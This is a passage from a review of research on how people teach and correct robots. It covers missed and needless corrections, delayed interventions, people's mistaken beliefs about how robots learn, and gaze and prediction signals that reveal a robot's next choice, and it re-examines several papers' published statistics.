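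Wang and colleagues reported that people trusted the incompetent robot too much and missed its failures, and distrusted the competent one and corrected it needlessly, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

| Rate, as published | Competent robot | Incompetent robot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failing attempts that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% | < 0.0001 |
| Share of successful attempts that people corrected | 9.8% | 2.0% | 0.0171 |
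| Share of uncorrected attempts that were failures | 7.1% | 4.1% | 0.0220 |

The first difference is about 1.1 standard deviations and the second about 0.6. Needless corrections to the competent robot varied widely between participants (standard deviation 17 percentage points), so a few participants probably gave most of them. A fourth rate, the share of corrections that were needless, did not differ significantly between the robots.

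The researchers had also expected legible motion to make people's predictions more accurate, but found no significant effect. With only ten people in each group, they may have missed a modest one.

They attribute the reversal to people holding a competent robot to a high standard and stepping in at the first sign that it may fall short, while giving an incompetent robot the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. The timing of the corrections fits this account. With legible motion, people took hold of the competent robot after an average of 13.6 seconds, with 16 percent of its path left, and of the incompetent robot after 14.8 seconds, with 4 percent left. Results were similar with predictable motion.

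The competent robot had also strayed less from the correct goal when people corrected it. The needless corrections may partly explain this, because by definition they interrupt an arm that is heading the right way. The timing analysis also treats every correction as independent, although each participant made many, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the statistical significance of the result.

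### A problem with the published rates

The rates in the table do not match the number of corrections that the same paper reports. Thirty people each supervised 64 attempts by the incompetent robot, for a total of 1,920, of which 1,440 were due to fail. If people missed 11.3 percent of those failures and needlessly corrected 2.0 percent of the 480 successes, they made about 1,287 corrections, but the paper reports 1,411. For the competent robot, the rates imply about 608 corrections, but the paper reports 539.

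The most likely explanation is that the paper swapped some labels. Missed corrections can be divided by the number of failing attempts, which measures how well the person predicts failure, or by the number of uncorrected attempts, which measures how reliably the lack of a correction indicates success. If the paper swapped these two rates, and did the same with needless corrections, the numbers agree closely. On that reading, people missed 34 of the competent robot's 480 failures (7.1 percent) and 59 of the incompetent robot's 1,440 (4.1 percent), and needlessly corrected about 6 percent of each robot's successes.

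On this reading, the first of the original expectations was right, and people missed more failures by the robot they had reason to trust. The difference was small, though, and did not last. When Wang and colleagues left out the first eight attempts, the two rates were 4.0 and 3.1 percent, which is not a significant difference. They suggest that this gap occurs while people are still working out how good the robot is. The results do not support the second expectation, that people would correct the incompetent robot needlessly.

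The swap would also explain the apparent reversal even if people treat the two robots the same way. Suppose a teacher misjudges one attempt in sixteen, regardless of which robot they are watching and whether the attempt will succeed or fail.

| Over 64 attempts | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures corrected / missed | 15 / 1 | 45 / 3 |
| Successes left alone / needlessly corrected | 45 / 3 | 15 / 1 |
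| Share of silences that hide a failure | 1 of 46 (2%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| Share of corrections that are needless | 3 of 18 (17%) | 1 of 46 (2%) |

The bottom two rows show the same pattern as the published result. The pattern arises because teachers have three times as many failures to miss with the incompetent robot as with the competent one, and three times as many successes to interrupt with the competent robot.

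Some of the paper's practical advice depends on which reading is correct. Wang and colleagues suggest that a competent robot might make an occasional harmless mistake on purpose, to reduce the work of needless corrections. But if people correct both robots needlessly at the same rate, there is little reason to do this. Wang and colleagues also recommend that learning algorithms give silence less weight when the robot is competent. With the labels swapped, the competent robot had failed in 2.8 percent of the cases where teachers stayed silent, and the incompetent one in 11.3 percent, so algorithms should instead give silence less weight when the robot is incompetent.

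The timing results do not depend on these labels. In 2026, Wang and colleagues at the same laboratory analysed 3,585 corrections from 120 people doing the same task. Many came very late, when little of the movement was left to change. A model that used seven features of the robot's motion was better at predicting whether and when people would step in than one that used only the efficiency of the path, which is the noisily rational model's explanation for the decision. Most predictions improved when the robot's distance from its goal was left out, which suggests that people attend more to whether the arm moves as they expect than to how far it still has to go.

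### How a robot's errors change the correction

A robot's mistakes also affect the kind of feedback people give. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed 62 people six videos of a robot arm making a salad. In two of them, it added the right ingredient. In the other four, it poured from an empty cup, spilled onion outside the bowl, failed to grip the tomatoes or added dishwasher pods. Participants gave feedback on each video and marked the part it applied to.

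One group of 32 participants could either rate the robot's behaviour as good or bad, or choose an instruction, such as "move left" or "close gripper". When the robot made an error, they marked a shorter stretch of video, spent longer on their feedback and were more likely to give an instruction. All three tendencies were stronger for errors they considered more severe. The other 30 participants wrote whatever feedback they liked. They wrote more about errors than about successes but spent no more time on them, and the evidence that they marked a shorter stretch of video for errors was weaker.

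The error with the dishwasher pods shows how a teacher's belief about the cause of an error can change the feedback. Some participants told the arm to move to a cup with the right ingredient, but more participants simply rated this error as bad than any other. One explained that "it is not about movements, more like not knowing a concept". That theory was plausible, but the robot would have received only the word "bad". Many of the written comments also pointed out the error without saying how to fix it. A few were encouraging, such as "you'll get it next time" after the arm missed the tomatoes, which a robot could mistake for praise.

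The participants reacted to recordings, so they never saw the robot respond to their feedback. Someone who teaches a robot in person may change their approach depending on whether the robot improves.

The effort behind a physical correction is also a poor guide to what the person meant. Learning algorithms often assume that people trade effort against precision, so a harder push should be more exact. In the Yale experiment, effort and precision were weakly correlated in every condition, at most 0.18. The correlation was 0.01 for the incompetent robot with legible motion, significantly lower than the 0.18 for the same robot with predictable motion.

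### What wrong labels do to a learner

Wang and colleagues argue that missed corrections do more damage than needless ones. A needless correction still shows the robot a way to do the task that the person accepts, while a missed one can lead the robot to record a failure as correct behaviour.

How much a missed correction misleads a robot depends on what the robot assumes about the person. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 that the laptop matters to the person. It assumes that a person who cares about the laptop would stop a close pass nine times out of ten, and that one who doesn't would stop it one time in ten. If the arm passes close and nobody intervenes, the probability falls to 0.1. After a second such pass, it is about 0.01. But a person who cares might let half of these passes go because they expect the arm to swerve in time. A robot that knew this would have lowered the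 probability only to 0.36 and then 0.24. If the laptop does matter, the first robot has become almost certain of something false because it didn't account for its teacher's mistaken expectation that the arm would swerve.

A late correction puts wrong labels on the moments before it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor takes over just before the crash, the robot learns how to avoid hitting a tree but may not learn to stay on the path. Some algorithms treat a short period before each intervention as bad and reward the remaining time when nobody intervenes. If an arm starts drifting towards a laptop three seconds before the person reacts, and the algorithm penalises only the last second, it rewards the first two seconds of drifting.

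In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues noticed that some supervisors saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the robot would recover. They therefore ask the supervisor afterwards roughly how late each intervention was, and use the answers to work out which earlier actions were at fault. In simulation, this led to fewer crashes than methods that ignore delay. They also assume that supervisors wait longer as a robot improves, because they trust it more. The Yale timing results suggest the opposite, although each person's robot in that study stayed equally competent throughout, so nobody could build up trust in a robot as it improved.

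People may be reacting to a lack of progress rather than to single bad actions. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks while it learned. When people intervened, the robot's actions were about as good as at other times, but its progress had stalled or begun to reverse. The action that caused the problem could therefore have come some time before the intervention, among actions that a learner would have marked as approved.

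The corrections in these recordings were also worse than the demonstrations of the same task, and they often disagreed with the method the robot eventually learned. For example, a robot might learn to grasp an object from the left while the person keeps steering it to the right, even though both ways work. Teegavarapu and colleagues point out that supervisors cannot see everything the robot has learned, so they may steer it towards a different solution without knowing it already has one.

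When four people supervised simulated robots on two tasks, Q-OIL did best, ahead of algorithms that take corrections or silence at face value. A method that copies the corrections did only moderately well, and *RLIF*, which penalises the behaviour that leads to an intervention, did not learn within the time allowed. Q-OIL treats a correction as a hint about what to try next and uses success at the task to judge whether the hint was good. This works when the robot can detect whether it has succeeded, as it can with a peg in a hole. It would help less with the laptop, because only the person knows what distance is too close.

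Even a supervisor who never misses a correction may not give a robot enough information to learn the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a lunar lander with a supervisor who stops it only when it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid every intervention by landing gently or by never going near the ground, and a learner that tried only to avoid interventions stayed in the air. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the absence of interventions identifies the right behaviour only if the supervisor's interventions are informative enough to rule out everything else. Their alternative is to start with a robot that already has some idea of the task and keep it close to that behaviour while it learns to avoid interventions. Without such a starting point, an arm that people stop only when the coffee gets close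 to the laptop could avoid being stopped by never picking up the cup.

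## Mistaken beliefs about how the robot learns

A person can step in at the right moment and know exactly what the robot is doing wrong, yet still correct it badly if they misjudge what it will learn from the correction. Someone who levels the coffee cup as it passes the laptop may think the arm will now keep cups upright everywhere, when it has learned to do so only beside the laptop. Devidze and colleagues studied misjudged learning rates, but real people make a wider range of mistakes about how robots learn.

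### How people explain a robot's learning

In *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), 34 people watched two simulated robots learn by reinforcement, trying out actions and coming to favour those that earned more reward. One robot cleaned a room laid out as a grid, and the other pushed a box of medication across a table. After videos of an early, middle and late stage of each robot's learning, participants estimated how much the robot had learned and described how they thought it learned.

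Participants were good at comparing the robots' progress, noticing that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and that the other robot overtook it later. Their explanations were less accurate. The cleaning robot's program keeps a value for each move from each square and adjusts it after every move, but one participant thought that the robot had divided the room into quadrants and worked through them from right to left. Many participants mentioned trial and error or reward, which is reasonable, while others described reasoning and memory much like a person's. Only eight statements explicitly named machine learning or reinforcement learning, although everyone had just read an introduction to it.

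These participants only watched, so the study cannot show whether their explanations would have made them worse teachers. In a 2019 experiment that Hilpert and colleagues cite, Ho, Cushman and colleagues found that people who did teach used rewards to communicate what they wanted, whereas a reinforcement learner tries to maximise its total reward. Suppose a teacher gives a robot 1 point for each step towards a goal three steps away, meaning "this is the right way", and nothing for a step back. The robot earns 3 points by walking to the goal and stopping, but 10 by stepping forward and back ten times.

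### What people would do to help

After each video, the same 34 people also wrote how they would help the robot learn the task better. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, sorted the 204 answers into the four parts of what they call the TOSS framework:

- A trigger is the behaviour that prompts the person to step in, such as an arm that keeps overshooting.
- An objective is what the person wants to change, which may be how the robot moves, what it achieves or what it knows.
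- A signal is what the person gives the robot, for example praise, advice, a demonstration or, deliberately, nothing.
- A strategy is the person's overall approach, such as coaching the robot, rebuilding it or making the task easier.

Teachers can respond to the same behaviour in opposite ways, depending on what they compare it with. If a push only just misses the target, a teacher who compares it with the arm's earlier attempts may praise it, while one who compares it with the finished task would correct it. Some participants chose to do nothing because they wanted to let the robot explore, and others because they thought it had already mastered the task. An algorithm that takes silence as approval would treat both groups the same way.

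Many answers also relied on abilities the robots did not have. Participants wanted to tell the cleaning robot where the dirt and the vases were, or to give it a map, but its learning program could use neither. Others proposed adding a sensor or removing some of the vases. The 2026 paper suggests that people coach a robot until they think it can't improve any further, then try to change the robot or the task. It also suggests that people focus less on single steps and more on the whole task as the robot improves.

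The categories and their frequencies at the three stages come from people's written answers. One researcher did most of the coding, and others reviewed it. The loop that connects a trigger to an objective and a signal is the researchers' interpretation. They propose using it to build more realistic simulated teachers but do not test this. Nobody in the study taught a robot, so the answers show what people would like to do, which may differ from what they do when a robot responds.

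### Comparing what the teacher meant with what the robot learned

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to use teachers' own words to detect their mistaken beliefs about how a robot learns. Their 150 participants taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle like sudoku, with tokens that differ in colour, shape and size. In each of up to 25 lessons, the participant showed the robot three tokens. If all three were blue, the robot learned the concept "blue", and if each was a different colour, it learned the rule that colours must differ. Participants had to work out how the robot learned without being told.

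With each lesson, participants typed what they meant to teach, in ten words or fewer. The robot never received these words. A language model, ChatGPT 4 Turbo, matched them to a list of concepts that the robot could learn, and a program then calculated the Mental Model Mismatch score:

mismatch = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned) / (concepts learned)

A score of 0 means everything the robot learned was intended. If the robot learned nothing, the score is 1. In one of the paper's three examples, the printed formula does not produce the published score.

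| Intended | Learned | Score by the formula | Score in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different colours | Different colours | 0 | 0 |
| Different colours and shapes | Different colours | 0 | 0.5 |
| Large tokens | Small tokens | 1 | 1 |

The formula does not count anything that the teacher intended but the robot failed to learn. Dividing by the number of intended concepts would give the published 0.5, but the paper does not make clear which version was used for the participants' feedback.

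One group of 50 received positive, mixed or negative feedback based on the running average of their scores. A second group was told only whether the robot had learned anything in the last lesson, and a third received neither kind of feedback. In all three groups, the robot filled in the puzzle after every fifth lesson to show what it could do.

| Feedback | Final teaching score (out of 13) | "I have a correct mental model" (1 to 5) |
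|---|---|---|
| Based on the teacher's intention | 10.52 | 2.06 |
| Whether the robot learned anything | 9.54 | 2.24 |
| Neither | 8.88 | 2.28 |

Feedback based on intention clearly beat no feedback (p = 0.0032). Its advantage over the simpler feedback is much less certain. Richter and colleagues report p < 0.05 from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, but the usual two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.10. The simpler feedback did not differ significantly from no feedback.

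Intention plausibly matters because a teacher's examples may not match it. Suppose someone wants to teach "large" but shows three small tokens. Feedback based on intention shows them that something went wrong, whereas the simpler feedback indicates that the lesson worked, which encourages whatever theory led them to choose those tokens.

However, it is doubtful that participants came to understand the robot better. Richter and colleagues infer better understanding from the faster teaching, but participants could also have taught faster by repeating whatever earned approval. Participants' ratings of their understanding did not improve, as the researchers acknowledge, and all three groups were very frustrated. The paper also does not compare how the mismatch scores changed in each group, which would have tested understanding more directly.

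The feedback itself may have been hard to interpret. People in the intention group gave lower ratings of how well they knew how the supervisor's score worked than people with the simpler feedback did (1.78 against 2.24 out of 5). By the twentieth lesson, one perfect or useless lesson could move the running average by only 0.05.

### How far a demonstration carries

Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, studied a different misjudgement, about how far a robot will generalise from what it sees. They measure teaching in two ways:

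efficacy = situations the robot can handle / situations it needs to handle

efficiency = efficacy / number of demonstrations

If a robot can pick 80 of the 100 plants in a tray after eight demonstrations, the efficacy is 80 percent and the efficiency is 10 percent per demonstration. If it can pick 60 after four, the efficacy is 60 percent but the efficiency is 15 percent per demonstration. A teacher can therefore score higher on efficiency by stopping early, even though the robot ends up less capable.

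Sena and Howard attribute two common teaching failures to teachers' mistaken beliefs. Some teachers overestimate what the robot can do, so they stop too soon and leave some situations undemonstrated. Others give redundant demonstrations, which the paper calls "ambiguous", because they underestimate how much the robot learns from each one.

In their first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small arm through a maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting area, and the researchers tested this at 140 points. Without feedback, people tended to give too few demonstrations, and only seven taught the robot reasonably well. When a screen showed which starting points would now succeed and which would fail, everyone taught the robot to succeed from nearly all of them. Median efficiency rose from 7.6 to 13.4 percent. The paper describes this as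 an improvement of about 180 percent, but the new figure is about 1.8 times the old one, which is an improvement of 76 percent. Everyone taught under each condition, and the paper does not mention varying the order, so practice may explain part of the gain. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next made no significant difference.

The second experiment took place at a plant nursery, where 36 workers taught a full-sized robot arm to remove plants from a tray of 100. Each worker had three sessions of up to 15 minutes. Nine workers got no feedback until the end of a session. For another nine, the robot repeated the demonstration it had just seen. A third group could choose which plants to test the robot on. For the last group, the robot attempted the five plants in the corners and centre of the tray after every demonstration.

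| Feedback during teaching | Mean efficiency | Redundant demonstrations | Plants not covered (of 2,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 54 | 499 (18%) |
| Repeat of the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 (23%) |
| Tests chosen by the teacher | 15.3% | 39 | 485 (18%) |
| Five fixed tests | 23.5% | 6 | 827 (31%) |

The fixed tests almost eliminated redundant demonstrations. They raised efficiency to about 1.7 times the average of the other groups, and to about 2.2 times by the third session. But the workers who used them also left the most plants uncovered. Sena and Howard suggest that these workers either stopped too soon or ran out of time. Each test took about 25 seconds, so five took about two minutes, and nobody could have completed more than seven rounds. The feedback corrected the belief that the robot needed to see similar examples again, but it did not make the robot more capable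 within the time allowed.

Teachers who chose their own tests did little better than those with no feedback, probably because they did not know which tests would be informative. Another group watched the robot repeat the last demonstration. This did not show them how it would handle other plants, but they were the only group in which nobody demonstrated on the wrong plant.

Another approach is to train the teacher. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), novices could check a quality score for possible examples as often as they liked before giving the robot one pair, and their teaching improved. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) reports two experiments with 32 novices each, one with a simulated arm and one with a real arm. A program chose the arm's position, and the participant indicated how it should move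 from there. For eight rounds, half the participants then saw an arrow showing the correct movement beside their own.

Across the experiments, the trained group's teaching became about 79 percent more accurate, and about 64 percent more accurate for a second skill that the training had not covered. However, participants may have learned to indicate movements more precisely without learning how the robot generalises. The program had already made the difficult choice of which positions to demonstrate, and the researchers could draw the correct arrow only because they had set the target skill themselves.

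### When the robot learns

Teachers can also be wrong about when the robot learns. If a robot arm updates only after the session, a person who thinks it learns from each push sees no change and pushes again. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, propose a scale for how closely learning follows teaching. At the lowest level, the robot learns nothing from the session. At the second, it updates once, after the session. At the third, it updates after each attempt or milestone, and at the highest, it learns continuously. Hybrid levels cover robots that combine these, for instance by adjusting their grip constantly but their route only overnight.

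Researchers place a robot on the scale twice, by when it updates and by when the teacher first gets a sign of an update. The robot in the Yale experiment by Wang and colleagues would be at the bottom by the first measure, since its paths were fixed in advance, but much higher by the second, because participants were told that it learned in real time. Teachers can make the opposite error and think a continuously learning robot isn't learning if its behaviour looks the same until its weights have changed a good deal.

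Dallas and colleagues applied the scale to 20 published papers, drawn from the 195 references of one overview, but collected no new data from people and ran no simulations. In one of these papers, a robot's gaze made it seem to be learning, and people adapted their demonstrations to it although its internal model never changed. In another, a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations but learned only after the last one. People who taught it valued varied demonstrations more than people whose robot stayed still. A false impression of when a robot learns may therefore sometimes improve teaching, though the new positions alone could have encouraged variety.

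The review also links updating the robot only once, at the end, to redundant demonstrations and slower teaching. Some of the underlying studies changed the learning method as well as the timing, so they cannot isolate the effect of the teacher's belief. None of the 20 papers described a robot that learned purely continuously, so the top of the scale is untested.

### What a rating tells the robot

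When a robot learns from ratings, its algorithm may not treat a number the way the teacher meant it. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people rate a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a card game in which the player looks for three cards that are either all the same or all different in each of four features (number, shape, colour and shading).

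Nearly all the teachers gave a correct answer full marks or close to it, but they gave partial credit for different things. Suppose the robot picks two of the three right cards, but its selection satisfies the rule for only one feature. A teacher who counts right cards will rate this fairly well, but one who counts features will rate it poorly. Statistical models of the ratings suggested that nine people considered only the cards, seven only the features and 20 both.

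Both methods give the correct answer the highest rating. To test whether that is enough for teaching, Georgiou and colleagues used each person's model to rate 10 million simplified boards and trained a separate neural network on each set of ratings. The networks found the correct answer on 3.2 to 100 percent of new boards, averaging 62.9 percent. Guessing would succeed about 1.8 percent of the time, so the worst network had learned almost nothing, even though its teacher was consistent. People who knew more about machine learning did not produce significantly better networks.

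The study observed differences in people's ratings but only simulated how those differences affected learning. The statistical models used in the simulation only approximate each person's ratings, and another learning algorithm might have learned better from them. Participants also knew that the robot would not change during the session, so they could not discover that they were teaching it badly.

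A more concrete question might reduce the variation. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked people what percentage of a task the robot had completed, and found that the answers were likely to be more consistent across people. The robot can also adapt to the teacher by inferring their teaching strategy along with their preferences, as in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019).

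Comparisons can cause similar misunderstandings. Many algorithms learn from which of two short paths a person prefers, and are designed on the assumption that the person compares the total reward along each. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that people's choices are better described by how far each path falls short of the best possible decisions.

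Adding up the rewards along a path and thinking ahead to the best final total can lead to different preferences. In the study's delivery game, each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose a vehicle is ten moves from the goal. One path makes four moves, collects two coins and ends up still ten moves away. The other makes four moves straight towards the goal. The first path has the higher sum of rewards, −2 compared with −4. But the best possible final total is 38 points after the first path and 40 after the second, so a person thinking ahead prefers the second. An algorithm that assumes people only add up the rewards along each path would infer that this person dislikes coins or values something else about the direct path.

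Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer without changing what they want. They trained ten people to add up rewards and ten to measure the shortfall, and compared them with ten who received no such training. Both trained groups followed their rule more closely. Training people to measure the shortfall led to better learned reward functions, but training them to add up rewards led to comparatively poor ones.

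In a new game with different rewards, people trained to add up rewards still did so more than untrained people, but training in the shortfall rule had no significant effect. The researchers suspect fatigue, since participants who had learned the shortfall rule reported more trouble concentrating and applying the rule.

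## Robots that signal their next guess during teaching

Many of these mistaken beliefs persist because a teacher finds out what a robot has learned only when it next attempts the task. A robot can reveal more during the lesson by showing what it is about to do or what it predicts the teacher will do. It might look at a cup before reaching for it, or at the shelf where it predicts the teacher will put the cup. The teacher can then respond without stopping to test the robot.

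### Training Sophie to bake a cake

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* describes a 2006 experiment that provided some of the earliest evidence that teachers would use such signals. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal built a video game in which eighteen people taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake in a kitchen with a shelf, a table and an oven. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, sent Sophie back to the start.

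Participants could teach Sophie only by sending rewards between −1 and 1 with the mouse. They could click on an object to show that a reward was about it, but could not demonstrate the task or tell Sophie what to do. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone afterward. All but one taught the task successfully.

Sophie used Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning that keeps a value for each action in each situation. After every action, the program updated that action's value:

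new value = old value + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × best value in the next situation − old value)

Suppose all the values start at 0, and the person gives a reward of 1 when Sophie puts the tray in the oven. Ignoring the game's small penalty for every step, the value of that action rises to 0.3 and no other value changes. On the next attempt, the value of the action just before it rises by about 0.07, even without a new reward. The reward has no visible effect until Sophie is back in the same situation, so a teacher who expects an immediate reaction may conclude that the reward did nothing.

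The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session and averaged 0.77 overall, although the researchers had expected people to send fewer rewards as they got used to the game. In interviews, people said they came to realise that their rewards were helping, even though Sophie did not react at once. Many quickly came to see Sophie as a learner that improved in stages, which is a fair description of Q-learning. But sending more rewards as the session went on did not suit Q-learning, which benefits more from early rewards than later ones.

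People also tried to use rewards as advice. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a suggestion to pick it up. The program credited every reward to the action Sophie had just taken. If Sophie had just put the flour back on the shelf, a reward that meant "take the bowl" taught Sophie to put the flour back. The program also ignored which object the person had clicked. Many people worked this out from Sophie's behaviour and stopped clicking on objects as the session went on.

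About 70 percent of the rewards were positive, and most people favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some participants thought encouragement would work better. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people may also have stopped sending negative rewards because Sophie never visibly responded to them. They proposed having Sophie undo its last action after a negative reward, to show the teacher that it had received the reward.

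The participants were therefore willing to revise their beliefs about the learner, but they had little to go on except its mistakes.

### Looking before acting

Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, had Sophie look at objects before acting. The program selected the actions with the highest or nearly highest values, and Sophie looked for one second at the object each action involved. It looked at one object if one action was clearly best, and at up to four in turn if four were about equally good. A player could see which actions Sophie might take next and, from how long it kept looking, how uncertain the choice was.

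Players of this version could also send guidance by right-clicking on the object that Sophie should use next. Sophie then chose among the actions involving that object. Without guidance, it chose at random, with higher-valued actions more likely to be picked. Guidance is most useful when Sophie is undecided. A click that singles out one of four equally likely actions resolves 2 bits of uncertainty, while a click on the object of the only action being considered resolves none.

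Thomaz put the game on the web and collected data from more than 75 players. The test of gaze compared players whose Sophie looked at objects with players whose Sophie did not, and its statistics imply that 53 people took part in that comparison. Both groups could send guidance. With gaze, 79 percent of guidance came when Sophie had three or fewer actions to choose between, and 48 percent when it had three or more. Without gaze, the figures were 85 and 36 percent. Moments with exactly three actions count in both categories, so it is possible to work out the share for each number of actions:

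| Actions Sophie was choosing between | Share of guidance without gaze | Share of guidance with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 64% | 52% |
| 3 | 21% | 27% |
| 4 or 5 | 15% | 21% |

With gaze, players gave a larger share of their guidance when Sophie was undecided, although about half still came when there were only one or two actions to choose from. The evidence for this shift is moderate. For the published differences, Thomaz's one-sided tests gave p-values of 0.015 at low uncertainty and 0.027 at high uncertainty. Two-sided tests would roughly double these, to 0.03 and just over 0.05.

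The gaze also changed how long players had to respond. Without it, Sophie waited the same time before every action, but with it, Sophie waited longer when there were more candidate actions, which gave players more time to send guidance when it was most useful. The longer pause could have caused some of the shift even if no player understood what the gaze meant. Thomaz intended the pause to invite guidance, and a designer may not mind whether the shift came from the pause or from players understanding the gaze, but the experiment cannot show that players had a more accurate belief about Sophie.

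The comparison measured when players gave guidance, but not whether Sophie learned faster as a result. In separate tests in the thesis, Sophie needed fewer attempts and failed less often when players could send guidance than when they could only send rewards. Better-timed guidance would plausibly help too.

### Signals from physical robots

Thomaz also tested a wider set of signals on Leonardo, a robot with a movable face and ears. Twenty-one people who had never used it taught it the names of three coloured buttons and then asked it to turn them all on. The robot sometimes misheard a name or missed a pointing gesture, and if the teacher overlooked an error while teaching the names, it would cause trouble when the robot had to turn the buttons on. In one version, Leonardo looked at the button the person pointed to and shrugged when it could not interpret an instruction. In the other, it gave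 this information only when the person asked. Thomaz reports that the expressive version significantly improved the sessions. Several signals changed at once, including blinking and shifts of posture, so the improvement may not have come from gaze. *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Cakmak, 2009) likewise reports that a robot called Junior used signals about its learning to reduce the effect of errors.

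A later paper, *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (Matarese and Sciutti, 2020), shows more precisely when teachers respond to a robot's gaze. In its experiment, 23 people trained iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, to point to balls in a set order, with five balls on the table. They rated the robot continuously with a joystick as it moved. Each person took part in two sessions. In one, the robot only pointed. In the other, it looked at the ball before pointing, and its face showed whether the last action had turned out better or worse than expected. When uncertain, it also moved its hand around in the air before looking at a ball.

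When the robot pointed without looking first, people began their feedback about halfway through the pointing movement on average. When it looked first, they began during the look, so they had judged the choice before the robot started to point. A robot that received feedback this early could in principle switch to another ball before making the mistake. The study did not establish that the earlier feedback was more accurate or taught the robot more.

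The hand movement was less successful. People tended to give negative feedback while the robot's hand was in the air, strongly when it went on to choose the wrong ball and slightly when it chose the right one. The researchers think people had noticed that the robot needed help and were trying to communicate something. But a robot that takes the joystick signal as a reward would treat this feedback as a penalty for its choice, even when the choice was correct. A longer study by Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues (2021), *Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, again found that gaze showed the robot's next intention well, but that people sometimes misinterpreted movements meant to show uncertainty.

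### Predicting what the teacher will do

Sophie and iCub could reveal their next action because they were doing the task while the teacher watched. When a person teaches by demonstration, the person acts and the robot watches, so it has no next action of its own to reveal. Huang and colleagues proposed in 2019 that it should predict the teacher's next action instead. Their robot learns to sort objects into bins, as in their simulations, and it signals in four steps:

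1. The teacher picks up an object.
2. The robot calculates how likely the teacher is to choose each bin, averaging over all the weights it considers possible.
3. It looks towards the most likely bin, at a speed proportional to that bin's probability.
4. The teacher puts the object in the correct bin, and the robot updates its estimate.

Suppose the robot is 80 percent sure objects go in the nearest bin and 20 percent sure they go in the bin with the same shape. It assumes a teacher picks the bin given by the true rule 90 percent of the time and each of the other two bins 5 percent. The teacher picks up an object that is nearest to bin 1 but has the shape of bin 3.

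probability of bin 1 = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73

probability of bin 3 = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22

The robot looks towards bin 1 at 73 percent of its top speed. Seeing that the robot expects the wrong bin, the teacher puts the object in bin 3. This raises the probability of the shape rule from 0.2 to 0.82. When the teacher picks up another object of the same kind, the robot looks towards the bin with the matching shape at 75 percent of its top speed.

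The teacher learns much less from the signal if both rules put the object in the same bin. The robot then looks towards the correct bin at 90 percent of its top speed whichever rule it favours, and the demonstration does not change its estimate of the rules. A teacher who picked only such objects would see confident, correct predictions from a robot that still had the wrong rule. The signal also comes after the teacher has chosen the object, so it can improve only later choices.

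Testing the robot interrupts the lesson, and letting the robot ask questions takes control of the lesson from the teacher. Huang and colleagues wanted a signal that would avoid both problems.

### The online study

Huang and colleagues tested the signal online with 87 people, who taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. Participants first completed a practice task and passed a quiz on the rules. The researchers told them to give as few examples as possible while making sure the learner had understood.

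Each person taught the learner twice, first without the signal and then with it. With the signal, the learner's avatar moved to the bin it predicted and said it thought the object belonged there, so teachers didn't have to guess what the movement meant. Once the object was in the correct bin, the learner said whether it had been wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned people to learners with different starting points. One started with all weights equally likely. A biased learner strongly favoured the nearest bin for every object, so it was already right about the inner ring and wrong about the outer one. Another had no feature for shape, so it could never learn the outer-ring rule.

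To measure errors in people's beliefs, the researchers asked them at the end how well the learner had understood each rule:

error in belief = teacher's rating of the learner (0 to 1) − learner's actual accuracy (0 to 1)

A teacher who rates the learner at 0.9 when its accuracy is 0.5 has an error of 0.4. A negative error means the teacher underestimated the learner.

The effects of the signal depended on the learner:

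| Learner | Error in the teacher's belief | Choice of examples | Learner's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | Smaller for both rules | No increase reported in outer-ring objects | No significant difference |
| Biased towards the nearest bin | No significant reduction reported | More outer-ring objects | Higher |
| No feature for shape | Smaller for the outer-ring rule | More outer-ring objects, and more examples in total | Lower |

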